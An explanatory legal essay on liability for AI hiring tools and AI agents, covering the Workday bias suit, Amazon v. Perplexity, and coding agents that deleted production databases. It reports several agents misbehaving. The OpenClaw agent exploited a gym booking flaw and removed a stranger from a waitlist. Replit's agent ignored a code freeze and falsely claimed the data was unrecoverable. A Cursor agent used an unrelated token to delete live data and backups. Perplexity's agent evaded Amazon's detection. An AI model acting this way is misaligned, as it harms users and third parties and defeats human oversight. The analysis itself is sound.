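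Private lawsuits have become more important because the federal government has withdrawn from enforcement in this area. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that in April 2025 President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. The order does not prevent applicants from suing.

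### From one applicant to more than 15,000

On 16 May 2025, Lin preliminarily certified a nationwide collective action for the age claim. In a collective action, the court approves a notice to people in a similar position, who must opt in to join. Mobley had asked to include everyone aged 40 or over who had applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and been "denied employment recommendations". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) believed this was the first US decision to preliminarily certify a collective over alleged age discrimination by AI in hiring.

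Employers use Workday's recommendations in different ways, but Lin found that common evidence could show whether the system disadvantaged older applicants. Workday could contest this after the two sides exchanged evidence. Later in 2025, Lin refused to shrink the collective, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Shrink Collective Action Alleging AI Hiring Bias*. The website AI Standard of Care lists a ruling of 29 July 2025 that brought features from HiredScore, a company Workday had acquired, into the case. People had until 7 March 2026 to join the collective, and more than 15,000 did.

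The collective's claim depends on whether the age statute lets job applicants sue for disparate impact, which is unsettled. Workday argued in January 2026 that only employees can. HR Dive notes that the federal appeals courts for the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits had taken that view. A 2017 ruling from Lin's own court had gone the other way, but Workday argued that it could not stand after the Supreme Court told judges in 2024 to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Lin disagreed and ruled for the applicants on 6 March 2026. In July, Lin refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. If the Ninth Circuit eventually adopts Workday's reading, the collective's claim will fail.

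By then, three more named claimants had also joined Mobley, with new claims of sex discrimination and claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. The 2024 complaint had accused Workday of helping its customers break that Act, but the claim failed because Mobley had not alleged that any particular employer discriminated or that Workday knew of it.

The new version accused Workday itself of breaking the Act, and Lin let it proceed on 22 June 2026. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Workday is directly liable under the Act for regulated activities it carries out for employers, whether or not those employers are liable. Applicants in other states can also rely on the Act because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its Californian headquarters. Lin kept a claim that the tools infer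 illness from signs such as medical leave. A claim of bias against Asian Americans and a theory based on Workday's hiring of its own staff failed because the claimants had not obtained permission to add them.

On 14 September 2026 the claimants asked Lin to certify class actions as well. Workday opposed that request and asked Lin to break up the age collective in two filings on 10 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

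### Workday's defence and its customers' exposure

Workday denies discriminating and says it is "a software vendor that made none of the decisions" the plaintiffs challenge. Its filings describe three features. Candidate Skills Match compares a CV with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters. Two different companies built them, and each customer decides whether to switch them on. Workday therefore argues that a court could only decide separately for each job whether Workday acted as an employer's agent.

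It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000 people at all. The claimants report rejection or silence both from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is a serious argument about causation, since a feature that was off cannot have rejected anyone. But it does not show that the two groups of employers rejected older people at the same rate. A log of which features processed each application would show who was scored, and Bot Mutiny notes that the filings do not establish this for any applicant.

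According to Workday, the claimants' expert did not analyse age because the data that Workday and others provided did not include it. The company told Fortune (2025) that its tools are not trained to use or identify race, age or disability. That may prevent open discrimination, but a tool can treat older people worse without using their age. Bias is also harder for both the vendor and a claimant to detect without age data, though graduation years could provide a rough estimate of applicants' ages.

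If Workday persuades the court that its customers made the decisions, the customers become the obvious defendants. The Supreme Court said in 1978 that employers can't avoid discrimination law by delegating their hiring. Paul Lopez, an employment lawyer quoted in Tripp Scott's *Workday's AI lawsuit defense puts responsibility on users*, expects the employer to bear the liability in the end, though the employer might argue that the vendor sold it defective software. Employment Law Worldview reports that other claimants have already sued employers over such tools. A Connecticut law in force since October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

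### Better tests or better paperwork

A vendor that may have to pay for biased screening has a reason to test for bias before applicants find it. Vendors also face pressure from customers. Fisher Phillips, a law firm, advises employers to ask vendors for records of bias testing and for contractual assurances. Dickinson Wright (2025) advises employers to document their own tests before and after they start using a tool. Workday announced two outside accreditations for responsible AI in June 2025, a month after Lin certified the collective. The timing does not prove that the lawsuit was the reason, and accrediting a company's commitment to responsible AI does not show that a particular tool passed a bias test.

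Vendors benefit less directly from testing under disparate impact law than under negligence law, because care alone is no defence if their tool still disadvantages older people. A test that finds a disparity can also become evidence against a vendor that doesn't fix it, so some companies may prefer not to test. *Operational Agency* suggests that courts treat an AI system's safety features as evidence of the care its makers took. This would give vendors more credit for testing, but a disparate impact claim is not about whether the vendor was careful.

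The other response is for the vendor to say in its documents that the customer makes the decision. Workday's website once promoted automatic decisions about candidates. In 2025 the company told Fortune that customers have "full control and human oversight" of hiring. The statements could both be true of different settings, but the first helped Mobley's case and the second helps Workday's defense. Other vendors have reason to change their wording too, since rewriting a website costs less than testing a model.

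Changing the contract's wording alone should not protect a vendor under the 2024 ruling, because Lin looked at the function that employers had delegated. A recruiter who rejects 200 low-scoring applicants in two minutes has probably left the decision to the software, whatever the contract provides. Under European data protection law, it also matters whether a human reviewer has real influence. A vendor that wants to rely on its customers' control could require recruiters to open each application before rejecting it, and could record how often they disagree with the score. These measures would also make the tool easier to control. A simpler tool that only applies the employer's own criteria would protect the vendor more, although those criteria could also be discriminatory.

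The March 2027 hearing could affect whether vendors test their tools. If Judge Lin accepts that the vendor's role as an agent varies too much between employers for a group case, vendors will learn that customisable settings protect them from large claims, even if nobody has tested the tools. Few rejected applicants could afford to sue alone. If the group claims survive, a fault in a shared model could cost a vendor enough to justify looking for it.

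New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have an independent auditor check automated hiring tools for race and sex bias before using them, however the courts rule on agency. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to Mills. The audit does not have to cover age bias, the claim on which more than 15,000 people have joined the case against Workday.

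## Amazon tries to keep a shopper's AI agent off its site

Workday says its customers make the decisions its software carries out. Perplexity, an AI company, has made a similar argument about its users, and so far it has worked. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an AI agent that can shop on Amazon in the user's account. Amazon sued in November 2025 to keep the agent out and won an injunction the following March. In August 2026 an appeals court lifted the injunction because, on the evidence so far, the user, not Perplexity, had entered Amazon's computers.

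### What passes between the shopper, Perplexity and Amazon

Comet runs on the user's computer and works much like Google Chrome, except that the user can switch on an AI agent called the Assistant. Judge Milan Smith of the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit described how the Assistant shops in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026).

1. The browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it on the user's screen.
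2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers work out what to do next and send instructions back to the user's computer.
4. The Assistant follows them in the browser, which requests the next page from Amazon.

*Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital rights group EFF filed with Mozilla and others in support of Perplexity, states that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. It also states that Perplexity's servers receive pictures of the user's account pages and direct the Assistant through the site.

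Amazon may not be able to tell such a visit from an ordinary one. With each request, a browser normally sends a user-agent string, a short text that identifies the software. Perplexity decided not to use a string that would have revealed the Assistant and allowed Amazon to block it. Amazon still identified and blocked the Assistant at first, and the companies dispute whether Perplexity then knowingly altered the string.

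Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not enter its store, and it repeated this after the launch. According to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025), the core of Amazon's complaint is that Perplexity doesn't disclose when Comet is shopping. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a competing product that undermines its advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Amazon launched its own AI agents in 2025.

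### Whose permission counts

A shopper's account is on Amazon's servers, so both the shopper and Amazon have some claim to decide who may enter it. Amazon sued Perplexity under the CFAA, the federal law against unauthorised access to computers. It had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation or exceeded its authorisation, obtained information by doing so, and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year. Amazon also sued under California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, which covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes it "to be accessed".

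Judge Maxine Chesney of the US District Court for the Northern District of California thought the case was close but granted the injunction on 9 March 2026. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". Amazon easily showed a loss because its staff had spent many hours building tools to detect and block Comet. The order barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and required it to destroy the Amazon data the agents had obtained. The order never took effect because first Chesney and then the Ninth Circuit suspended it for the appeal.

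Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision. Power Ventures ran a website that showed people their contacts from several social networks on one page. It rewarded users who invited their friends to join, and it caused messages to be sent to those friends within Facebook. Facebook told Power by letter to stop, Power carried on, and the court held it liable under the CFAA. Power could reasonably have believed that its users' consent was enough only until it received the letter.

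If the same rule applied to Comet, Amazon's case on authorisation would be strong, because it had told Perplexity to stay out both before and after the launch. But authorisation matters only if Perplexity accessed Amazon's computers at all. Chesney's short order gave little attention to that question, and some lawyers thought this was a gap in the ruling. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, McCarthy (2026) recalls having called the ruling "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the CFAA to this technology.

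### The appeals court decides who entered

Stockopedia reports that at the June hearing, Judge Eric Tung said one could see the user as "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. He added that much of the case depended on finding the right analogy. On 4 August the panel instead viewed the user as the one who enters, with the Assistant as a tool.

Smith's opinion starts with the wording of the CFAA, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer. "Whoever" means a person or a company, so the Assistant itself cannot break this law. In 2021 the Supreme Court defined access as entering a computer system or a part of it, such as a file or database. Smith therefore asked whether Perplexity used the Assistant to enter Amazon's computers, and concluded that it did not, because receiving screenshots and sending back instructions did not by themselves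 amount to entry.

This is the least developed part of the opinion. Amazon had argued that the Assistant acts on its own initiative and that Perplexity's servers direct it, so its actions are Perplexity's. Smith accepted that the servers send instructions but did not explain in detail why directing the Assistant through Amazon's site doesn't count as using it to enter the site. The user chooses the task, but Perplexity's software chooses many of the steps, and the opinion gives no test for when choosing the steps matters more.

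The rule of lenity is a stronger argument for the result. It requires courts to read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. Courts must read the CFAA the same way in civil suits because it is mainly a criminal statute, which Congress wrote to combat hacking. Smith also worried that if Perplexity was violating the statute, its users could be guilty of conspiracy or of aiding the crime, and thought it unlikely that Congress had meant to expose people to prosecution for shopping with an AI agent.

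*Power Ventures* should have been a serious obstacle, because a three-judge panel ordinarily has to follow the court's earlier decisions. Smith pointed out that the 2016 judges had assumed that Power accessed Facebook's computers and had discussed only whether it was authorised. Smith said there were "several" differences between the cases but numbered only this one, and admitted that the earlier opinion implied that Power had gained access. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* finds a further difference in the technology, because Power's own systems caused messages to appear on Facebook without passing through a user's machine. That distinction is more convincing, though the opinion does not state it explicitly.

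Perplexity's preferred precedent, *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), was also a poor match. In that case, a district court refused to apply the CFAA to a browser extension that copied data Facebook had already sent to its users. The extension only collected data while users browsed normally, whereas the Assistant moves around the site.

The claim under the California statute failed for the same reason as the federal one. The reasoning is weaker here because the statute defines access to include causing input to a computer. Perplexity's servers send the Assistant instructions for navigating Amazon's site, which seems much like causing input. Smith acknowledged that California's definition might be broader, but held that the user was still the one who accessed Amazon.

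Amazon also had to show that it was likely to suffer harm that money could not repair. It argued that the Assistant might not pick the best price or delivery method, and that customers would then think less of Amazon. The panel found this too abstract, partly because shoppers who chose to use the Assistant might blame the Assistant instead of Amazon. The evidence on security was also thin, since only one of the risks that Amazon's expert described involved a shopping website, and that website belonged to a different company.

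### A narrow ruling and a new complaint

The panel did not decide whether a user's permission overrides a website's refusal, so *Power Ventures* still stands for companies that do access a website's computers. It also did not rule on contract or tort claims, or on whether Perplexity might, on different facts, control the Assistant closely enough to count as accessing Amazon's computers. The ruling concerned only a preliminary injunction, and a fuller record at trial could change the result.

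Suppose two companies sell the same shopping assistant, but one runs the browser on the customer's laptop while the other runs it on its own server and sends the customer a live picture. The same order reaches Amazon either way, but only the second company's computers contact Amazon's. The law firm Cooley considers the second design riskier for developers, and WSGR, another law firm, advises developers to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the websites their tools visit. Amazon has much the same reasons to object to both products, so it is odd for liability to depend on whose computer makes the connection. But people need to be able to tell in advance what a criminal law forbids, and developers can check where their traffic goes.

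On 18 August, Amazon asked for eleven of the court's judges to rehear the case. Its best argument, as reported in MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, was that a user may type only "order paper towels", and Perplexity's software then picks Amazon, presents the user's stored login details and clicks through the account. The visit is harder to call the user's own act when the user never chose Amazon. Perplexity's supporters could answer that a person who stores a login for a shop and asks for paper towels has agreed to the assistant using it. The court rejected the request on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

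On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. No court has ruled on this allegation, but it matters because the panel confined its decision to the record it had. Amazon could try the computer-crime claims again if that record proved wrong about how the Assistant works.

*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Amazon now relies more on contract. The panel had noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service, but it is customers who agree to those terms. If a developer has not agreed to them, Amazon might claim tortious interference, arguing that the developer wrongfully led customers to break their contracts. WSGR lists this among the theories still open, along with trespass to chattels (interference with someone's property,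 in this case Amazon's servers) and a federal copyright statute that forbids bypassing technical locks.

Amazon began blocking another AI agent, Meta's Muse, the evening before it filed the complaint. Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had declined to remove Amazon from Muse, and says that the agent can use passwords and payment details from secure storage without seeing them. Shoppers who sent Muse to Amazon got a pop-up that cited their own contract with Amazon, warning that an unauthorised AI agent "violates Amazon's Conditions of Use, to which our customers have agreed".

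### If the act is the user's, so may be the blame

Perplexity won by attributing the Assistant's visits to its users. That does users little harm when they buy paper towels, because Amazon gave them their accounts and wants their orders. The worst penalty they face for breaking Amazon's terms is probably a closed account. But the same reasoning could hurt a user whose AI agent does something the user had no right to do.

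On 10 August 2026, ABC News reported an Australian case in which a man named Andrew asked OpenClaw, an AI agent that people can run on their own computers, to book his gym classes. The agent found a flaw in the booking system and reserved classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was also fourth on the waitlist for a class that week, and the agent moved him up to third by removing the person at the top. It could not put that person back. The story rests largely on Andrew's own account.

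The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* explains that the booking software checked whether a customer could make a reservation, but not whether a cancelled booking belonged to the person cancelling it. The agent therefore didn't need to steal a password or bypass a security check to cancel someone else's booking, because the software accepted a request it should have refused.

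Andrew clearly intended to get into his classes, but his intent for the waitlist is less certain. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), he asked the agent to move him up the list, but according to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*, he only asked whether it could. A question is weaker evidence of intent than an instruction, and the agent described the cancellation as a test. Even an instruction to move him up would not have been an instruction to remove a stranger, although it is hard to move up a list unless someone ahead leaves. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the government's cyber security agency, accepted the news report's version in guidance it published the next day, describing the removal as something the user "didn't explicitly approve" (ASD, 2026).

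Australian law would govern a real claim, and the Ninth Circuit's ruling would not bind an Australian court. But applying the CFAA shows who could be held responsible. On the panel's reasoning, Andrew accessed the gym's computers and OpenClaw was his tool. As a customer, he was allowed to use the booking system, but nobody had allowed him to cancel other people's places. The statute requires intentional access, and if Andrew only asked a question, a prosecutor would struggle to show he meant to exceed his permission.

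The months of extra bookings could be more awkward for Andrew. If he learned how the agent had got them and kept them anyway, he would have accepted the benefit of the flaw. That would not prove he had originally meant to exploit it, but it would make him look less innocent if he then asked the same agent to go back to the system and get further up a list.

OpenClaw's developer would have a good defence under the CFAA. The agent ran for Andrew, at his request, and the developer accessed the gym's servers no more directly than Perplexity accessed Amazon's. The company that supplied the underlying AI model could say much the same, even if its servers determined each step. The software can't commit the offence because it isn't a person. So the agent may have done something the statute would forbid a person to do deliberately, without anyone having broken the statute. The problem is harder still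 when no user gave the AI agent its task.

The stranger could sue for negligence, which does not require intent. ASD calls the agent's behaviour specification gaming, meaning it achieved the objective through a loophole that conflicted with what the user wanted. This is a known risk, so a developer would struggle to argue that it was unforeseeable. Requiring approval before the agent changed another customer's booking would have prevented the harm. The agent identified the place as someone else's in its message, so the information needed to trigger that step was apparently available.

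But a lost place on a waitlist is worth very little, and nobody was injured and no property was damaged, so a court might award nothing. The gym could have a larger claim if it had to pay for repairs to its system. It would then have to explain why its software let any customer cancel anyone's booking, when checking would have taken almost no effort. Andrew might also have to explain why he gave the agent so much freedom. ASD advises people to use AI agents only for low-risk tasks and to approve what they do, particularly when other users could be affected. The developer would probably not be liable, and the stranger would bear the loss.

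### Free choice of tools against the power to check them

EFF welcomed the Ninth Circuit's ruling because it thinks large companies too often use the CFAA to "bully upstarts and innovators". A shopper may want an assistant that compares prices across shops and ignores advertisements. Amazon earns money from those advertisements and sells its own AI products, so it has commercial as well as security reasons to keep such an assistant out. If it could use a hacking statute to do so, a website could make a rival's ordinary product potentially criminal just by sending a letter. The panel also thought that keeping the Assistant off Amazon would reduce shoppers' choice and hold back a new technology without good reason.

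Amazon answered in its petition that website owners are "best positioned" to guard against rogue AI agents, MLex (2026) reports. The Australian case gives that argument some support, since the gym's software could have stopped the agent with a simple check, but it also shows that owners do not always take such precautions. A gym with poor software may not know that an AI agent is using its site. If agents had to identify themselves, it would at least know. A shop that recognised an AI agent could require the customer to confirm a large order, or slow down an agent that sent too many requests. It could also record the agent's actions separately from the customer's, which would help in a dispute over who ordered what.

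The ruling weakened the legal threat that websites can use to make developers identify their agents. Websites can still block the agents they detect, but this gives developers a reason to make their agents look like people. Amazon's spokesperson told Bloomberg that shopping agents should "operate openly" and respect a business's decision not to take part. A law could require AI agents to identify themselves without letting a dominant shop exclude them all. But the user-agent string that Amazon wanted would have both identified Perplexity's agent and let Amazon block it, so Perplexity had an obvious commercial reason to leave it out.

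The ruling gives developers a reason to send traffic through the user's computer. Users can then watch the browser and close it, but this setup doesn't make the agent ask before it pays or cancels, or keep a useful log. The panel's remark about control could discourage some developers from supervising their agents, since a company that directs an agent more closely is more likely to count as having itself entered the website. A remote stop button should be safe, because stopping an agent doesn't involve entering a site. Choosing each page for the agent comes closer to entry, and Perplexity's servers already send it directions.

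Contract law may give Amazon back some of what it lost, but mainly against its own customers. Amazon can require shoppers to use only AI agents that identify themselves. A shopper cannot change Comet so that it identifies itself, so they must either stop using it or risk losing their account.

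## A coding agent deletes a customer's database

When an AI agent harms its own user, the seller's contract largely determines who pays. Coding agents deleted the live databases of two software businesses, one in July 2025 and the other in April 2026. Both businesses got their data back, and neither appears to have sued. If the data had been lost permanently, they would probably have received almost no compensation under US law. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive does not compensate businesses at all.

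### Two deletions

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was trying out Replit, a service that hosts applications and has an AI agent that writes their code from descriptions in ordinary language. According to Fortune (2025), which drew on Lemkin's posts, the agent wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The project was under a "code and action freeze", meant to prevent any change to the live system. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) reports that Lemkin had also told the agent to show all proposed changes before making them. Since the agent could still alter the database, the freeze was evidently an instruction and not a technical block.

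The agent wrote that it had "panicked" and that nobody could restore the data. Lemkin tried anyway, and LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* reproduces the post announcing that "the rollback did work". The panic claim is poor evidence of what went wrong, because a language model generates explanations of its mistakes the same way it generates any other text. A log of the agent's commands would be more useful in court.

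Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion "unacceptable" and offered Lemkin a refund. Replit started separating development databases from live ones automatically, so that an agent working on a draft could not reach real data. It also improved its restore function and began work on a mode that lets the agent plan but not change anything.

The second deletion happened on 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, was using the coding agent Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of a system used for testing. The agent ran into a login problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It needed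 an access token, a string of characters that works like a password for software, and found one in an unrelated file. The agent deleted the volume, which contained the live database and its backups, in nine seconds.

The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and helped the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. By 27 April the hosting company, Railway, had recovered the data, apparently in full, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* reports.

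Railway already delayed volume deletions made through its website by 48 hours so that people could undo them, but it did not delay deletions that software requested directly. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), published a week after the incident, announced that the delay now applied to both.

### Why a negligence claim would struggle

A customer who lost data permanently could make a good case that somebody had been careless. Accidental deletion is an obvious risk, and Railway had already built a delay into deletions on its website. Extending that precaution to software took days, so the burden in Learned Hand's formula was small. The US Federal Rules of Evidence generally bar a claimant from using a later repair to prove negligence, but they would not exclude the website delay on that ground because it existed before the accident.

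The case against Cursor is less clear. Crane quotes a message in which the agent listed the rules it had broken, including one against running destructive commands unless the user asks for them. Cursor could argue that this rule was a precaution. The claimant would answer that Cursor could have blocked such commands with ordinary code.

Under the economic loss rule, even a careless defendant may owe nothing. The US Supreme Court explained the reasoning in *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986). Turbines on several supertankers had damaged only themselves, and the court held that the companies chartering the ships could not sue the turbines' manufacturer in tort. A business that buys a product can bargain for a warranty, insure itself, or pay less and take the risk. The court feared that contract law would "drown in a sea of tort" if a buyer could accept the risk for a lower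 price and then sue in tort anyway.

The rule doesn't cover damage to the claimant's other property. If a faulty battery burns down an office, the owner can sue for the office but not for the battery. The customer would therefore argue that the database is separate property from the agent that deleted it. US courts disagree about whether data count as this kind of property, and much of the case law comes from insurance disputes. In 2000 a federal court in Arizona treated the loss of a computer's programming as physical damage. In 2003 the Fourth Circuit held that data and software were not "tangible property" under AOL's insurance policy.

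A closer precedent is *Rockport Pharmacy v. Digital Simplistics* (1995), where the Eighth Circuit, applying Missouri law, held that a pharmacy could not recover in negligence for records its computer system had lost. A pharmacy that buys a system to keep its records can expect to bargain over what happens if the system loses them. The same reasoning fits Replit and Railway, which customers pay to store data. It fits Cursor less well, because PocketOS was using the agent on a test system and had not asked it to look after the live database.

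It also matters which state's law the contract chooses. Replit's current business terms choose California law, and Cursor's choose Texas law. In *Sheen v. Wells Fargo* (2022), the California Supreme Court refused to let a borrower sue a bank in negligence over its handling of a request to change a loan, because the claim arose from their contract. But in *Chapman Custom Homes v. Dallas Plumbing* (2014), the Texas Supreme Court held that a plumber who floods a house can be liable in negligence even if the plumbing was contract work, because everyone has a duty not to flood other people's houses. A customer suing under Texas law would compare the coding agent to the plumber, which is probably the best way to avoid the rule against negligence claims that arise from a contract.

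The car rental firms never agreed to Cursor's or Railway's terms, but they would have a different problem because they lost only business. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's highest court rejected similar claims by shops that lost trade after a leak drove residents out of the area. It had allowed a restaurant's claim against its landlord's slow building contractor in *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), but that contractor was working on the restaurant's own premises, whereas Cursor had probably never heard of the rental firms. The firms would have to claim against PocketOS under their contracts with it, and PocketOS could owe them far more than it could recover from its suppliers.

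Strict product liability would not avoid the difficulty, because the economic loss rule applies to it too. In the United States, strict product liability mainly helps people with physical injuries or damaged belongings.

### What the contract would pay

Replit's (2026) Commercial Agreement for business customers dates from February 2026, so it may differ from the terms Lemkin accepted. It provides the platform "as is" but promises that the platform will work materially as its documentation describes. In that documentation, Replit takes responsibility for backing up the databases it manages. If its agent destroyed one and Replit had no backup, the customer would have a reasonable claim for breach of contract.

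Customers of Anysphere, the company that makes Cursor, would find it harder to show a breach. As of September 2026, Cursor's *Terms of Service* disclaim all warranties. Under those terms, users who turn on the option to let the agent run code without confirming each command accept all the risks, expressly including data loss. Larger companies may have negotiated a separate agreement.

Suppose a small company on a cheap plan proves a breach anyway. It permanently lost its database, spent $60,000 rebuilding it, and lost $440,000 in profits. Both sets of terms exclude lost profits, which leaves $60,000. Both also cap the total. Replit's cap is what the customer paid in the twelve months before the incident. Cursor's is the greater of $100 and the fees for the previous six months.

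Replit's cheapest paid plan cost $20 a month in November 2026, according to Toolradar's *Replit Pricing 2026* (2026). Replit's *Pricing and plans* lists the next plan up at $100 a month. Toolradar (2026) lists Cursor's cheapest paid plan at $8 a month and a team plan for ten people at $300.

| Plan | Fees that count | Most the customer could recover | Share of the $500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit Core, $20 a month | 12 × $20 = $240 | $240 | 0.048% |
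| Replit Pro, $100 a month | 12 × $100 = $1,200 | $1,200 | 0.24% |
| Cursor Plus, $8 a month | 6 × $8 = $48 | $100 | 0.02% |
| Cursor Teams, ten users, $300 a month | 6 × $300 = $1,800 | $1,800 | 0.36% |

Extra charges for heavy use would raise these figures, and a customer who had only just subscribed to Replit would get less. Few lawyers would take any of these cases for a share of the winnings. The defendant's wealth doesn't affect the amount. SpaceX bought Cursor's maker in 2026 for $60 billion, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal*, and a customer on the cheapest plan would still get $100.

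Both caps apply to negligence claims as well as contract claims. Even if a customer had persuaded a Texas court that the agent was like the careless plumber, and so avoided the economic loss rule, the cap would still have limited its damages. Replit's agreement also requires customers to defend Replit if their use of the platform harms a third party. If the rental firms' software had run on Replit and the firms had sued Replit, PocketOS might have had to pay for the defence.

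Terms like these are common. ConductAtlas' *Limitation on all categories of damages* finds them on 281 of the 343 online platforms it tracks, and quotes a September 2026 version of Replit's consumer terms that excluded even direct damages. Cognition, which also sells a coding agent, disclaims liability in its *Master Services Agreement* for whatever follows if a customer doesn't review the output.

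Courts usually enforce these clauses between businesses, but California's Civil Code does not let a company contract out of liability for its own fraud or wilful injury. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that this rule applies to caps as well as complete exclusions, but left companies free to cap their liability for an ordinary breach of contract. An AI agent that ignores an instruction does not make its developer's conduct wilful. The customer would need evidence about the developer's staff, for example that they kept advertising a safety feature they knew did not work.

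Crane wrote in the post that a Cursor team member acknowledged "a critical bug" in Plan Mode in December 2025. Cursor promotes Plan Mode as a setting that keeps the agent from changing anything until the user approves. If Cursor had left such a bug in place and kept selling the feature as safe, a user who relied on it might have a fraud claim. But Crane does not claim that PocketOS was using Plan Mode, so the bug may be unrelated to its loss.

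A customer who believed the false message about Lemkin's backup might have paid $40,000 to rebuild a database that was available all along. That customer could also have a claim for negligent misrepresentation, as in the Air Canada case. But Air Canada had not put its contract terms in evidence, and a software company whose contract caps its liability probably would.

### The customer's own carelessness

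A token that could delete the live database was stored in a file on a PocketOS machine. Crane had created it to manage web addresses and writes that nothing on Railway's site warned that it could do more. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens were available, but conceded that the site did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest way to create a token gave it too much access.

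Crane describes every token as having full control, while Abdelwahab lists tokens that work only in one project or environment. A token confined to the test environment would have protected the live database. But apart from a separate system for outside applications, the tokens on Abdelwahab's list are restricted in where they work, not in what they can do there. So PocketOS apparently had no simple token that could change a web address but not delete a volume.

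In a negligence claim, a court would divide responsibility between the parties. If it put 60% of the blame on the customer for storing a powerful token and keeping no recent backup elsewhere, the customer could recover only $200,000 of its $500,000 claim in California, and nothing in Texas, which bars recovery by a claimant who is more than half to blame.

The customer's case is probably weakest on backups. Suppose a daily copy with another provider costs $50 a month, and the customer has a 1% chance each year of a $500,000 loss from losing all its data. Learned Hand's formula then compares $600 a year with an expected loss of $5,000, and the customer looks careless by the same test that it wants to apply to Railway. Crane answers that Railway sold volume backups as protection but stored them in the volume they backed up. Railway's documentation disclosed that wiping a volume deleted its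 backups, so a court would have to decide how carefully a small customer should have read it.

Contract law denies damages for losses that the customer could reasonably have avoided after the breach, though it does not usually divide blame by percentages. A customer therefore has to try restoring the database before paying to rebuild it. Replit's cheaper plan lets customers restore a database to a point up to seven days earlier, and the $100 plan extends this to 28 days. For a customer who notices a deletion on the tenth day, the longer window, which costs $80 more a month, would be worth much more than any claim under the agreement.

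In its documentation, Replit also makes customers responsible for approving sensitive actions and warns them to treat this as "a real review, not a click-through". That is a fair defence against a user who approved a deletion without reading the request, but it would not have worked against Lemkin, because the agent made the change without asking for approval.

### The EU's new directive

In the EU, Directive 2024/2853 on liability for defective products removes several of these obstacles. It applies to products that manufacturers put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, so it would not cover either incident. But online AI agents change constantly, and a substantial update after that date would probably bring an older agent under the new rules.

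A company that lost a $500,000 database would still get nothing under the directive, because only natural persons (human beings) can claim. A self-employed programmer can claim, but not for the loss of data used even partly for professional purposes. According to the directive's introduction, this exclusion is meant to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits. Physical property is excluded only if it is used exclusively for work, so a freelancer could claim for a laptop used for both work and films but not for a customer list stored on it.

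Private users are in a much better position. Crane's post mentions a Cursor user who asked for help finding duplicate articles and watched the agent delete a dissertation, the operating system and personal files. Suppose a new commercial agent does the same to Marta, a student in Lyon, in 2027. A data recovery firm recovers most of her files for €1,800. The agent's terms cap liability at €100.

The agent is a product whether it runs on Marta's laptop or in the cloud, and the company that built it counts as its manufacturer. If the fault lies in the AI model, the model's developer can also be liable as the manufacturer of a defective component, and Marta can claim the full amount from either company. She could not use the directive against a hobbyist who gave away an open-source agent outside any business.

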